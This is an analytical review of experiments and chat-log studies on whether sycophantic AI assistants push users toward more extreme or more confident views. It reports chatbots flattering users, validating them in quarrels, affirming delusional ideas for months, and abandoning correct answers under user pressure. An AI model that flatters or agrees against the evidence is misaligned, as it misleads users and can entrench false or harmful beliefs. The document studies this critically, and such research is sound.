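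Hameiri, Porat and colleagues (2014), in *Paradoxical thinking as a new avenue of intervention to promote peace*, tested the technique on Jewish Israelis before the 2013 election. According to Business Insider's *Scientists say there's a surprising way to change people's political views*, about 60% of the 161 participants were on the political right. Over several months, one group repeatedly watched short clips presenting the conflict with the Palestinians as a good thing that underlies Jewish identity, while a control group watched clips about tourism. The first group became more conciliatory and was still so a year later. Its members also reported voting more for parties that favoured a peaceful settlement.

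*Moderating attitudes in times of violence through paradoxical thinking intervention* describes a later field experiment that members of the same team ran during a period of violence. Participants with hawkish views again became more moderate over time. This supports the original finding, but it is not an independent replication.

The exaggeration has to be the right size. In *The Paradoxical Thinking 'Sweet Spot'*, Hameiri, Idan and colleagues (2020) recruited 201 Jewish Israelis who had disagreed with an editorial supporting health care for asylum seekers. Each participant then read one of four invented editorials that took their side, ranging from a moderate one to one that called asylum seekers a cancer. Among people with strong moral convictions on the subject, the second most extreme editorial made them more willing to reconsider than the milder ones did. The most extreme one was less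 effective because readers rejected it.

All four groups read something that agreed with them, and there was no control group that read nothing. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the stronger editorial made people more willing to reconsider or the milder ones made them less willing. The latter would support the second premise.

People may also accept an exaggerated argument that its author considers absurd. PsyPost's *The psychology of paradoxical thinking* describes later experiments on attitudes to prostitution. One message argued for legalising it because men enjoy it, while a milder one said it offers women relatively easy money. The researcher, Lifshin, was surprised that many participants accepted the milder argument. The more extreme message shifted attitudes, but it affected willingness to sign a petition only through that shift.

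So the effect of overshoot probably depends on whether the user finds it believable. Joan, who wants the street closed at weekends, may well agree if an assistant suggests that closing it all year would help the shops even more. But she may start to doubt the campaign if the assistant tells her that no civilised person would own a car. This fits the rule of Sabin-Miller and Abrams better than it fits the averaging rule.

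Paradoxical thinking is unlikely to protect many users of sycophantic assistants. It works partly by surprising people and threatening their identity, and flattering replies are meant to avoid both. The review *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* adds that it appears to be particularly effective in people whose views are already extreme. It might therefore slow their movement towards even more extreme views, but it offers less protection to a moderate who receives one plausible exaggeration after another.

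### When the other party agrees with everyone

In the experiments on echoing, the student who repeated others' arguments had to keep the assignment secret, so the other students could take the agreement as a real judgement of what they had said. Someone who suspects that an assistant agrees with everyone has reason to doubt its agreement, like the informed user in the Bayesian models. The explanations for why agreement moves people imply different effects of that suspicion, which the table lists.

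| Why the user's view might become stronger | What the assistant contributes | If the user suspects it agrees with everyone |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | Reasons the user had not considered | Good reasons still persuade, though the user may wonder what it left out |
| Comparison with others | Information about where other people stand | Little effect, unless the user believes its claims about other people |
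| Greater confidence | A second opinion | Weaker, because the agreement is no longer informative |
| Repeated expression | A reason to keep writing | No change |
| Echoed arguments | The user's own points in new words | Weaker if people value the approval, but unchanged if the echo only makes the points easier to remember |

Suspicion should therefore reduce the effect of praise more than the effect of one-sided reasons. It should do nothing to stop people from talking themselves into a stronger view.

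An assistant is also only one source, and Brauer and colleagues' results suggest that the number of people who agree matters more than the number of times they say so. But people may miscount. Weaver and colleagues (2007) examined whether hearing an opinion several times from the same person makes someone mistakenly think it is widely shared. If this also happens with chatbots, Joan might remember often hearing that closures help trade but forget that it was always from the same assistant. She might also ask three assistants and count their answers as three independent opinions, even though all three were responding to the same leading question.

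## What a single conversation with an agreeing assistant changes

The experiments on echoing and listening studied people talking to other people. Since 2025, three research teams have had about 7,200 people in total talk to chatbots or read their replies, and recorded what the participants thought or did next.

A neutral or critical chatbot can make people's views more moderate, so the most useful comparison is with people who did not discuss the subject. Only two of the teams included such a group.

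| | Rathje and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,285 | 2,405 | 1,510 |
| Subject | Four political issues | Personal quarrels | 30 decisions, most of them for money |
| Ordinary chatbot, with no instruction to agree | In two of three experiments | No | Yes |
| Group that did not discuss the subject | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main outcomes | Position and certainty | Conviction of being right, willingness to make amends | The decision itself |

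### Opinions on gun control and other issues

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, an article by Hedrih (2026), describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues. In the first, 1,083 people in the United States rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, then rated both again. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to affirm the person's view and another to question it. A third version had no instructions, and a fourth talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment had 1,019 participants, used GPT-5, and covered abortion, immigration and universal health care.

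According to Iyer, the agreeing chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, though he does not say which experiment the figures come from. If a point of extremity means a hundredth of the whole scale, these changes would move Joan's position from 2 to about 2.3 and her confidence from 60 to about 64. A shift that small would go unnoticed in a neighbour, but it came from one short chat.

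The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of users' views, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Iyer takes this to mean that the default model was not sycophantic in this setting. That seems plausible, since an assistant may be more careful about gun control than about a user's quarrel with a flatmate.

The same result is relevant to Downing and colleagues' finding that people can become more extreme just by repeating their views. People in this group talked about gun control while the control group talked about pets, yet their attitudes did not become measurably more extreme. Either a short chat involves too little repetition to matter, or something in the chatbot's replies offset its effect.

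### What the disagreeing chatbot did

The disagreeing chatbot is a test of the drift rules because its opposition should strengthen a user's view under the self-reinforcing rule of Kalimeris and colleagues but weaken it under the averaging rules.

Accounts conflict on how disagreeing chatbots affected users' views. The abstract by Rathje and colleagues reports that these chatbots lowered both extremity and certainty, and Iyer puts the fall in extremity at 2.28 points compared with the control group. Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines* reports that they lowered neither compared with that group. The accounts may refer to different experiments, but none reports the increase that the self-reinforcing rule predicts. That is a good reason not to extend the rule from tastes in videos to political opinions.

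A less polite chatbot might have provoked more resistance. In the experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants could tell whether a chatbot had agreed with them, but they recognised disagreement less often than agreement. They missed it most often when the chatbot was on their own political side. The paper suggests that the chatbots' respectful tone made their disagreement less obvious, and people are unlikely to resist disagreement they haven't noticed.

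Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments judged the disagreeing chatbots to be highly biased and the agreeing ones to be unbiased. Seeing the agreeing chatbots as unbiased resembles the naive user's mistake in the Bayesian models. It also suggests that few users will have the suspicion that could protect them from an assistant that agrees with everyone.

After talking to an agreeing chatbot, participants also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The disagreeing chatbot lowered these ratings, according to Futurism. Someone who comes to see herself as unusually well informed might dismiss her neighbours' objections more readily, but self-affirmation theory suggests that feeling good about herself could make her more willing to listen.

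### Separating facts from validation

An agreeing chatbot usually tells Joan that she is right and gives her reasons to think so. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, which had 1,183 participants. Some agreeing chatbots supplied facts about the issue, while others only validated what the person said. The disagreeing chatbots came in the same two versions. The chatbots ran on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and no group talked to a chatbot without instructions.

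When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to an agreeing one ended up with more extreme views than people who had talked to a disagreeing one. Iyer reports no difference between the groups when the chatbots supplied no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment of the conversation.

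If they are right, people enjoy one part of sycophancy, but a different part changes their minds. An assistant could praise Joan's public spirit every day without affecting her view of the high street. Another could shift that view without complimenting her, by listing six studies in favour of the closure and none against it.

This conclusion rests on a significant difference in one pair of groups and a non-significant one in the other, which does not show that the two differences differ from each other. The sample was also split among so many groups that the experiment could have missed a modest effect of validation.

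Both comparisons were also between an agreeing chatbot and a disagreeing one. If agreement and disagreement without facts had each made people slightly more extreme, as the self-reinforcing rule predicts, the two groups would still have ended up equally extreme. When the chatbots supplied facts, some of the difference between the groups may have come from the disagreeing chatbot's facts making people more moderate. Comparing each group with the people who talked about pets would show whether either of these happened.

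The agreeing chatbot that supplied no facts comes closer than the others to pure mirroring, because it affirmed a position without adding much support. Under the averaging rules, mirroring leaves Joan at 2 and a contrary opinion pulls her back, so the two groups without facts should have differed. They didn't, which suggests that people give little weight to a chatbot's opinion unless it comes with reasons. If so, the weight *w* in the averaging rule is close to zero for a reply without reasons, and exaggerated praise would do little. For example, calling Joan's plan visionary would move her less than telling her about rising takings in the next town.

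### Being told you were right in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied a more personal question, whether someone had behaved badly towards another person. In two of their experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit. In each quarrel, the forum had judged the person whose role they took to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with that person. Participants did not know the forum's verdict, and each read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers told the disapproving model to be critical but polite.

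In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an agreeing or a critical chatbot for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues write in their preprint that they prompted people to recall ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly to leave room for participants' judgement to change.

Participants in all three experiments then rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table gives approximate averages, calculated from the differences and percentages in the paper.

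| | First imagined-quarrel experiment | Second imagined-quarrel experiment | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right, after criticism | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| In the right, after agreement | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Willing to make amends, after criticism | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Willing to make amends, after agreement | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

All six differences between agreement and criticism are statistically significant. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the quarrel was imagined, so nobody would receive the letter.

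The paper reports that agreement increased people's conviction that they were right, but every comparison is with a critical reply. Criticism may have lowered people's conviction while agreement left it unchanged. Average conviction after agreement was nearly the same in all three experiments, and the effect was smaller in real quarrels mainly because people who had been criticised were more convinced there. Perhaps people already think they behaved fairly reasonably in their own quarrels, and criticism weakens that belief only slightly. The experiments involved different people and different quarrels, so this pattern is only suggestive.

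Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and say that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. A group that discussed their quarrels with nobody would have avoided this problem. The tendency to read neutrality as approval may also explain how an assistant can be sycophantic by omission. If Joan describes shouting at a shopkeeper and the assistant moves straight on to drafting her next letter, she may conclude that shouting was fine.

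### Tone, labels and trust

The first experiment with imagined quarrels also varied the tone of the reply. Half of the participants read a warm, human-like version and half a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on people's conviction that they were right or on their willingness to make amends. Approval had about the same effect in either tone, so making an assistant sound less warm is unlikely to solve the problem.

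This seems to conflict with the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which validation without facts appeared to do little. The results may differ partly because Rathje and colleagues removed the facts, while Cheng and colleagues removed the warmth but kept the approval and any reasons that came with it. The subject may matter too. A person learns little about gun control from a chatbot's opinion of it, but someone wondering whether they behaved badly in a quarrel wants an outsider's judgement, so the verdict can itself serve as evidence.

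The agreeing replies were also much less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view. Such a reply can persuade through what it leaves out, even if it contains no false claims and few new arguments.

In the second experiment with imagined quarrels, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the text was the same. Participants trusted the replies more and rated them as better when told a person had written them, but the label did not significantly change how much agreement affected their judgement of the quarrel. Knowing that an adviser is a machine therefore seems to offer little protection. People might be better protected if they knew that it agrees with nearly everyone, but the experiment did not test that.

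Agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. The Bayesian models predict this, because agreement from an impartial source is better evidence. But the researchers did not assign people to see the adviser as objective, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways.

Participants also trusted the agreeing chatbot more than the critical one. In the first and third experiments, their trust in its competence was 6% to 8% higher, and their trust in its integrity was 6% to 9% higher. Some called the agreeing chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. Conlon and Schwardmann also mention an experiment by Sun and Wang on attitudes to self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery increased trust but people's attitudes stayed largely the same.

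### Decisions with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann examined people's actions as well as their stated opinions. Each participant faced ten decisions from a set of 30. The researchers took the set from an earlier collection, so they could not choose decisions that would favour a particular result.

In one of them, the participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The amount doubles on the way but has a 10% chance of getting lost. Other decisions include how much to put into a stock fund whose value the participant receives a year later, and how many dull counting jobs to do for 25 cents each. Of the 30 decisions, 24 affected real payoffs, typically a few dollars at most. The rest were hypothetical, such as whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

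Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger little or a substantial amount. In about a third of the tasks, they then decided straight away. In the rest, they first talked for about three minutes to either an ordinary chatbot or one with an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each chat began with an editable, ready-made message stating the participant's leaning.

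If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already lean, the two sides should end up further apart. Without a chat, the average choices of the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.81. After a chat with the more sycophantic one, it was 1.00, which is statistically indistinguishable from the gap without a chat. The margin of error for the more sycophantic chatbot allows a widening of at most about 0.04.

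This result contradicted most experts' predictions. Of the 249 the researchers surveyed, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap. The ordinary chatbot significantly narrowed it in ten of the 30 tasks. The only sign of widening was a borderline result on how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and other decisions, or between questions with a right answer and matters of preference.

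The researchers think the gap narrowed because useful information in the replies outweighed the slant. In support of this, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors on questions with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. That result fits poorly with the idea that the chat confused people and made them choose more randomly. Having longer to think is also a poor explanation, because the gap narrowed no more in tasks that people spent longer on.

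Participants also became more certain that their final choice was the best one, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a right answer and 0.12 on the rest. But their choices became less extreme, and the chat did not make the two sides more confident in the directions they had first favoured.

The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one did but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. This suggests that extra agreement can add confidence without adding accuracy.

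### How one-sided the arguments have to be

The studies by Rathje and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann can both be right if the effect depends on how one-sided the arguments are. In the decision experiment, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% of the more sycophantic chatbot's. Across tasks and chatbots, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments meant about 0.011 standard deviations less narrowing.

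A straight line through these results predicts no change when about 80% of the arguments support the user, and a widening of roughly 0.2 when all of them do. The second figure is an extrapolation, because even the more sycophantic chatbot averaged only 77%. An agreeing chatbot that presents only facts on the user's side, as in the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, would be at 100%. The rule-discovery experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also fits, because its confirming chatbot showed people only examples that matched their guesses, and their confidence rose.

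Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the line reaches zero at 80% instead of 50% because people leaning one way are more likely to have overlooked the arguments on the other side, so an opposing argument influences them more. If Joan already knows four reasons to close the high street, a fifth adds little, while a first good objection may make her think again. An assistant that gives her four supporting points and one objection may therefore leave her more moderate, even if it is openly sycophantic.

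The share of supporting arguments also predicted the effect on decisions better than the chatbot's overall agreement did, and flattery predicted it least well. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' conclusion about facts and validation, though the two teams studied different subjects with different methods. Tests of assistants should therefore count the arguments on each side as well as record whether a reply sounds approving.

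### Instructed and ordinary sycophancy

One objection to these experiments is that a chatbot instructed to agree may be more sycophantic than the assistants people normally use. This objection has some merit, since Rathje and colleagues found an effect with their instructed chatbot but no significant rise in extremity with an ordinary one. In the decision experiment, the instructed chatbot was more sycophantic than all 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, but it still did not widen the gap.

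The objection is less convincing against Cheng and colleagues, because their agreeing chatbot approved of users about as often as unmodified GPT-4o and GPT-5 did, though the strength of its approval may have differed. The experiment also had no neutral group and no group that skipped the conversation, so it can only compare an agreeing assistant with a critical one. That comparison is useful to someone choosing between asking an assistant and asking a blunt friend, but less useful for predicting whether a person's views will become more extreme than they would have without any advice.

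The decision experiment covers more kinds of choice than the other two studies, but people's views on those choices may be unusually easy to moderate. Few people's pride depends on how many counting jobs they accept. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy could have stronger effects where someone's identity or self-image is at stake, citing the work on politics and personal conflict as suggestive evidence. On the other hand, the participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier. Under the averaging rule, such a weak anchor makes amplification easier, yet the ordinary chatbot brought the two sides closer together.

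### Whether participants guessed the purpose

People who rate their support for gun control before and after talking to an enthusiastic chatbot may guess what the researchers expect, and some might give the answer that seems helpful. This risk is greatest in the imagined quarrels, where participants had to answer as someone else would. That may partly explain why the effects were smaller in real quarrels, although real quarrels also differ in other ways.

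Participants guessing the expected result and acting on it probably doesn't explain the decision experiment's findings. If they had expected what the experts did and acted accordingly, the gap would have widened, but it narrowed with the ordinary chatbot. Most of their choices also had real consequences, and they did not know how the chatbots' instructions differed.

Participants in the political experiments judged agreeing chatbots to be unbiased, which is some evidence that they hadn't guessed the chatbots were set up to agree. If they had, they would probably have called the chatbots biased. Repeated ratings can also hide an effect, because a person who remembers their first answer may repeat it to look consistent.

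### What happens when the next argument arrives

Researchers could test for entrenchment by having Joan read the shopkeeper's letter after talking to an agreeing assistant, and having a similar person read it after a chat about pets. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Conlon and Schwardmann presented a new opposing argument between the conversation and their measurements. Rathje and colleagues report no measure of resistance to such an argument.

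The decision experiment offers some indirect evidence. The ordinary chatbot flattered people, agreed with them and also mentioned points against their leaning, and people's choices became more moderate. Being agreed with did not stop them from taking those points into account. But the objections came from the same friendly chatbot in the same conversation. Joan might react differently to a letter from a shopkeeper she dislikes, a week after her assistant took her side.

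The quarrel experiments suggest another way agreement could protect a mistaken view. Someone who does not apologise may never hear the other person's side, and so miss the evidence that would change their mind. They could remain open to argument but encounter fewer arguments. That would be narrowing rather than entrenchment, though an outsider might find it hard to tell which had happened.

### One step or many

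These experiments measured the effect of a single conversation on each subject. They also did not test the argument's third premise, because none measured whether the agreeing chatbots' replies became more extreme as participants did.

Participants in the decision experiment each had several conversations, and the effect did not change significantly over time. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.18 standard deviations in the first five tasks and 0.24 in the last five. Because every task concerned a new decision, no single belief could build up. The gap narrowed more among people who used AI tools at least weekly than among those who used them less often. That counts against the idea that regular use makes people easier to push, although regular users may differ from other people in many ways.

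The increase in trust that Cheng and colleagues found could help the steps accumulate. In Joan's case, the threshold for runaway growth was an overshoot *k* of 0.67, with a weight of 0.3 on the assistant's replies. If one agreeable conversation increased that weight by 8%, the threshold would fall to about 0.62. If the weight grew by 8% after each of ten conversations, the threshold would fall to about 0.31. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to bring the same people back to discuss the same subject and measure their views at the start of the second conversation.

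## Whether users return, and what builds up over weeks

The argument's fourth premise is that the steps do not fade and that other influences do not cancel them. For this to hold, people must return to the agreeing assistant, and part of each conversation's effect must last until the next one. Researchers know more about which assistant people want to use again than about what people still believe weeks later.

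### Which assistant people would choose again

In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 people to pick a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with a chatbot. One version validated the person's thinking, another challenged it, and a third was a popular chatbot with no special instructions. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post, describes the results. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. People who had talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that developed their own thoughts further. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

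Lee gives no effect sizes, so the preference could be strong or slight, but other teams found the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues report a greater desire to keep using the agreeing chatbot, and Futurism reports that participants in experiments by Rathje and colleagues were less inclined to reuse the disagreeing one.

In one of the five experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 participants each had a short chat about a personal problem with three chatbots: one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging. Without knowing which was which, they then picked the one they would most like to continue with. 54.6% chose the agreeing chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it had understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who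 preferred the challenging chatbot more often called its advice objective.

Just over half of the participants preferred agreement. The chats were only three turns long, which may favour a chatbot that is pleasant from the start over one whose objections take time to become useful.

These results concern what people say they would do. The closest evidence on whether they actually return comes from another experiment in the same paper, which asked people to talk to one chatbot twelve times over three weeks. Dropout rates did not differ significantly by whether the chatbot was agreeing, neutral or challenging. But the researchers paid people to keep coming back, so this shows only that people will tolerate a challenging chatbot when they are paid to.

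Users' preferences matter because developers could make assistants less agreeable fairly easily. Lee describes simulations by De la Rosa and Madisetti in which a single instruction not to reinforce a user's beliefs just to please them cut eight models' endorsements of delusional beliefs by 73.8%. But a company might not keep such an instruction if its customers liked the product less.

### When agreement makes answers wrong

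Users might turn against an assistant whose agreement makes it unreliable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to judge claims on their merits, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no extra instructions. They gave all four standard tests, including one in which a simulated user keeps pressing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each talked with one version about three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

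| Version | Correct after pressure, in the test | Discussions after which the opinion was further from neutral | Discussions after which confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to judge on the merits | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No extra instructions | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

People were less satisfied with the most accurate version than with any of the others. On five-point scales, they rated it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They also trusted it less than the version without extra instructions.

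The participants never saw wrong answers, so this does not mean that they forgave them. The errors emerged in the test with the simulated user, while the participants discussed policies on which reasonable people differ. The study also did not separate what the assistant said from how it said it, so people may have disliked a brusque manner. In another part of the study, 198 people used the same four versions to improve two emails. The final emails were about equally good in every group, so those users also had little reason to penalise sycophancy.

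Users can only penalise errors they notice. Naveed and Fain cite work by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. Joan could find out from next year's takings that her assistant was wrong about the shops, but by then she may have relied on it for months. If she asks it whether she was right to be short with her sister, she may never find out whether its answer was wrong.

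Participants rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one on respect, satisfaction or trust. This suggests a limit to the pressure on developers, since a company might gain little approval by making this model more flattering. However, with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference.

The table's two right-hand columns are relevant to the second premise, that agreement moves people further the way they lean. If it does, opinions should have strengthened most often with the strongly sycophantic version, and they didn't. People changed their ratings in about 37% of discussions, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Neither result differed significantly between versions. Talking about a subject may have made people surer whatever the assistant said, as Downing and colleagues' experiments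 on repeated expression would suggest. No group skipped the discussion, so people may also have reported higher confidence simply because the researchers asked them again.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

A single conversation cannot show how much of its effect lasts until the next. Iyer's figure for one chat with an agreeing assistant is about 4 points of added certainty. Suppose Joan starts at 60 out of 100 and gains 4 points in each chat. If a tenth of her accumulated gain fades between chats, she reaches about 89 after twelve chats. If half of it fades, she levels off at about 68.

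The three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is the most direct test of whether these effects build up over time. Its researchers call it the first longitudinal experiment on the effects of sycophantic AI. They recruited 1,400 adults who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and reported results for 1,364. Some talked to an agreeing, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o four times a week, for at least seven turns each time. Others had no chatbot and only answered surveys at the start and end.

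Participants picked their topics from 16 prompts about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user was considering something unwise, or had already done it, so that agreement could do harm. To make the neutral chatbot, they had a second program remove any validating language from its replies, because GPT-4o tends to agree even when not told to. The table compares participants who used the agreeing chatbot with those who used the neutral one.

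| What people reported | When | Difference with the agreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Every conversation | Higher from the start, and rising faster |
| Helpfulness, mood, intention to follow the advice | Every conversation | Higher, but not growing |
| Certainty about their own perspective | Every conversation | None that was significant |
| Preferring close friends and family to the chatbot for advice | Every week | Smaller preference, by 0.37 points out of 7 |
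| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | During the three weeks | Lower, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 |
| Intellectual humility, feeling understood by other people, rating oneself above average | Beginning and end | None that was significant |

Only the feeling of being understood grew from one conversation to the next. It also grew with the neutral chatbot, but more slowly. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the growth must have come from the users.

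Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. This is some evidence against the worry that both kinds of chatbot strengthen people's views, which would have raised certainty in both groups.

The greater willingness to take advice from the chatbot appeared early in the weekly surveys and then persisted, so it did not build up gradually either. The abstract's statement that users "became nearly as likely" to seek advice from the agreeing chatbot as from friends and family makes the change sound more gradual than it was. In the averaging rule, amplification becomes easier if the weight Joan gives her assistant keeps increasing. Helpfulness ratings and intentions to follow advice are imperfect measures of that weight, but neither rose over the twelve sessions.

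Some results from single conversations look weaker in light of this experiment. Rathje and colleagues found that talking with an agreeing chatbot once led people to rate themselves further above average. Here, three weeks with one had no significant effect on how people compared themselves with the average person, though they showed a borderline tendency (*p* = .080) to rate themselves more favourably than the particular people in their lives.

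The researchers also ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people, who each had one conversation about a conflict. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues had found large differences in how people judged their quarrels, but they compared agreement only with criticism. The later result does not overturn the earlier one, because the two teams measured different things, but it strengthens the suspicion that much of the earlier difference came from the criticism.

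However, the experiment could not have shown a belief becoming entrenched, because people talked about friendships, jobs and habits, and nothing in the design brought them back repeatedly to one disputed claim. Someone who discusses her sleep on Monday and her brother on Wednesday gives the assistant no single view to amplify. The assistant also had no memory of past chats, so it couldn't continue an earlier conversation, which removes part of the third premise. The certainty result therefore shows that people do not become surer of themselves in general, but not whether Joan would become surer about the high street after discussing it twelve times.

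### Whether other people still get a hearing

The experiment is more informative about the other half of the fourth premise, which concerns outside influences. Under the averaging rule, Joan's neighbours moved her to a milder position. An assistant that only mirrored her could keep her at 2 if it replaced them.

A shorter experiment in the same paper suggests how that might begin. In it, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either an agreeing or a neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expected it would take more effort to make that person understand (an effect of 0.18 standard deviations). They were also more inclined to feel they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26).

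Over the three weeks, though, people with the agreeing chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, but enjoyed that time a little less. The drop in satisfaction was 0.2 standard deviations, which puts the average person with the agreeing chatbot at about the 42nd percentile of those with the neutral one. The researchers' analysis links the drop to how close the chatbot came to matching the people in participants' lives at making participants feel understood.

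So users had not stopped seeing other people, at least within three weeks. But time with other people is a rough measure of their influence on a particular view. Joan could see her friends as often as before but stop mentioning a subject she feels she has settled with her assistant. To detect this, researchers would need to ask people what they talked about as well as how long they spent together.

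### Logs from people who came to harm

Some people have used an assistant for far longer than any experiment has lasted. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient.

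The researchers drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain and had another language model, a version of Gemini, apply them. On a sample of 560 judgements, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as more than 80% in one place and, averaged across participants, more than 70% in another.

The definition of sycophancy here is broad enough to include summarising what the user has just said to signal understanding, which occurred in 36.3% of chatbot messages. Good listeners do this too, and the experiments by Itzchakov and colleagues suggest that good listening can make people's attitudes less extreme. The 37.5% of chatbot messages that attributed grand significance to the user or to what the user had said are stronger evidence of sycophancy.

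Moore and colleagues describe such overshoot as common in real conversations. The chatbot rephrased the user's idea, extended it, and told the user that it had large implications. In one exchange, a user mentioned a thought about whether an AI could feel stillness, and the chatbot called it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". Benchmarks that only record whether a model agrees would count this the same as mild agreement.

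The assistant also seemed to follow the user. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also tended to continue for more than twice as many messages after a romantic message as after other messages. This correlation would appear even if the romance didn't keep people talking, because a person who is already attached to a chatbot will both say so and keep writing.

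How the researchers selected the logs limits what we can learn from them. Some participants answered a survey seeking volunteers who felt a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The researchers then excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. This is a sensible way to study what a spiral looks like, but it means every log contains one.

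Nineteen such cases could come from twenty thousand users or from several hundred million, and the logs don't show which. Calculating a rate of harm also requires counting the users who were not harmed.

The cause is just as hard to establish. Suppose 80% of the messages these 19 people received were sycophantic, and heavy users who stay well receive the same share. Then the amount of sycophancy would not explain who was harmed. Sycophancy might still be dangerous for a vulnerable minority, but showing that would require comparing vulnerable people who received more of it with similar people who received less. The illness could also increase the sycophancy. Someone entering a manic episode writes more and makes bolder claims, which gives the chatbot more to affirm, and might have become deluded without the chatbot.

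The sample may also leave out the most entrenched beliefs, because a person who still thinks they have discovered faster-than-light travel has no reason to report being harmed. Many of those who volunteered must have come to doubt what they once believed, although relatives submitted some of the logs. Psychiatry's standard manual defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. The codes record whether a message expresses a delusion, but not how sure the user was or what eventually changed their mind.

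Despite these limits, the logs show that assistants in ordinary use have affirmed and expanded plainly false ideas for months, which simulations of spirals cannot establish.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used automated tools to check 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that the assistant was undermining users' grasp of reality, their value judgements or their control over their own actions. Because the total number of conversations is known, the study can estimate how often these signs appeared.

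About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, and about one in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that this distortion had happened. Signs that users' actions had been distorted appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The researchers detected no cases in which users' value judgements had been distorted.

These shares are small, but for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers estimate that they amount to about 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential for distorting reality and about 48,000 in which distortion has visibly happened.

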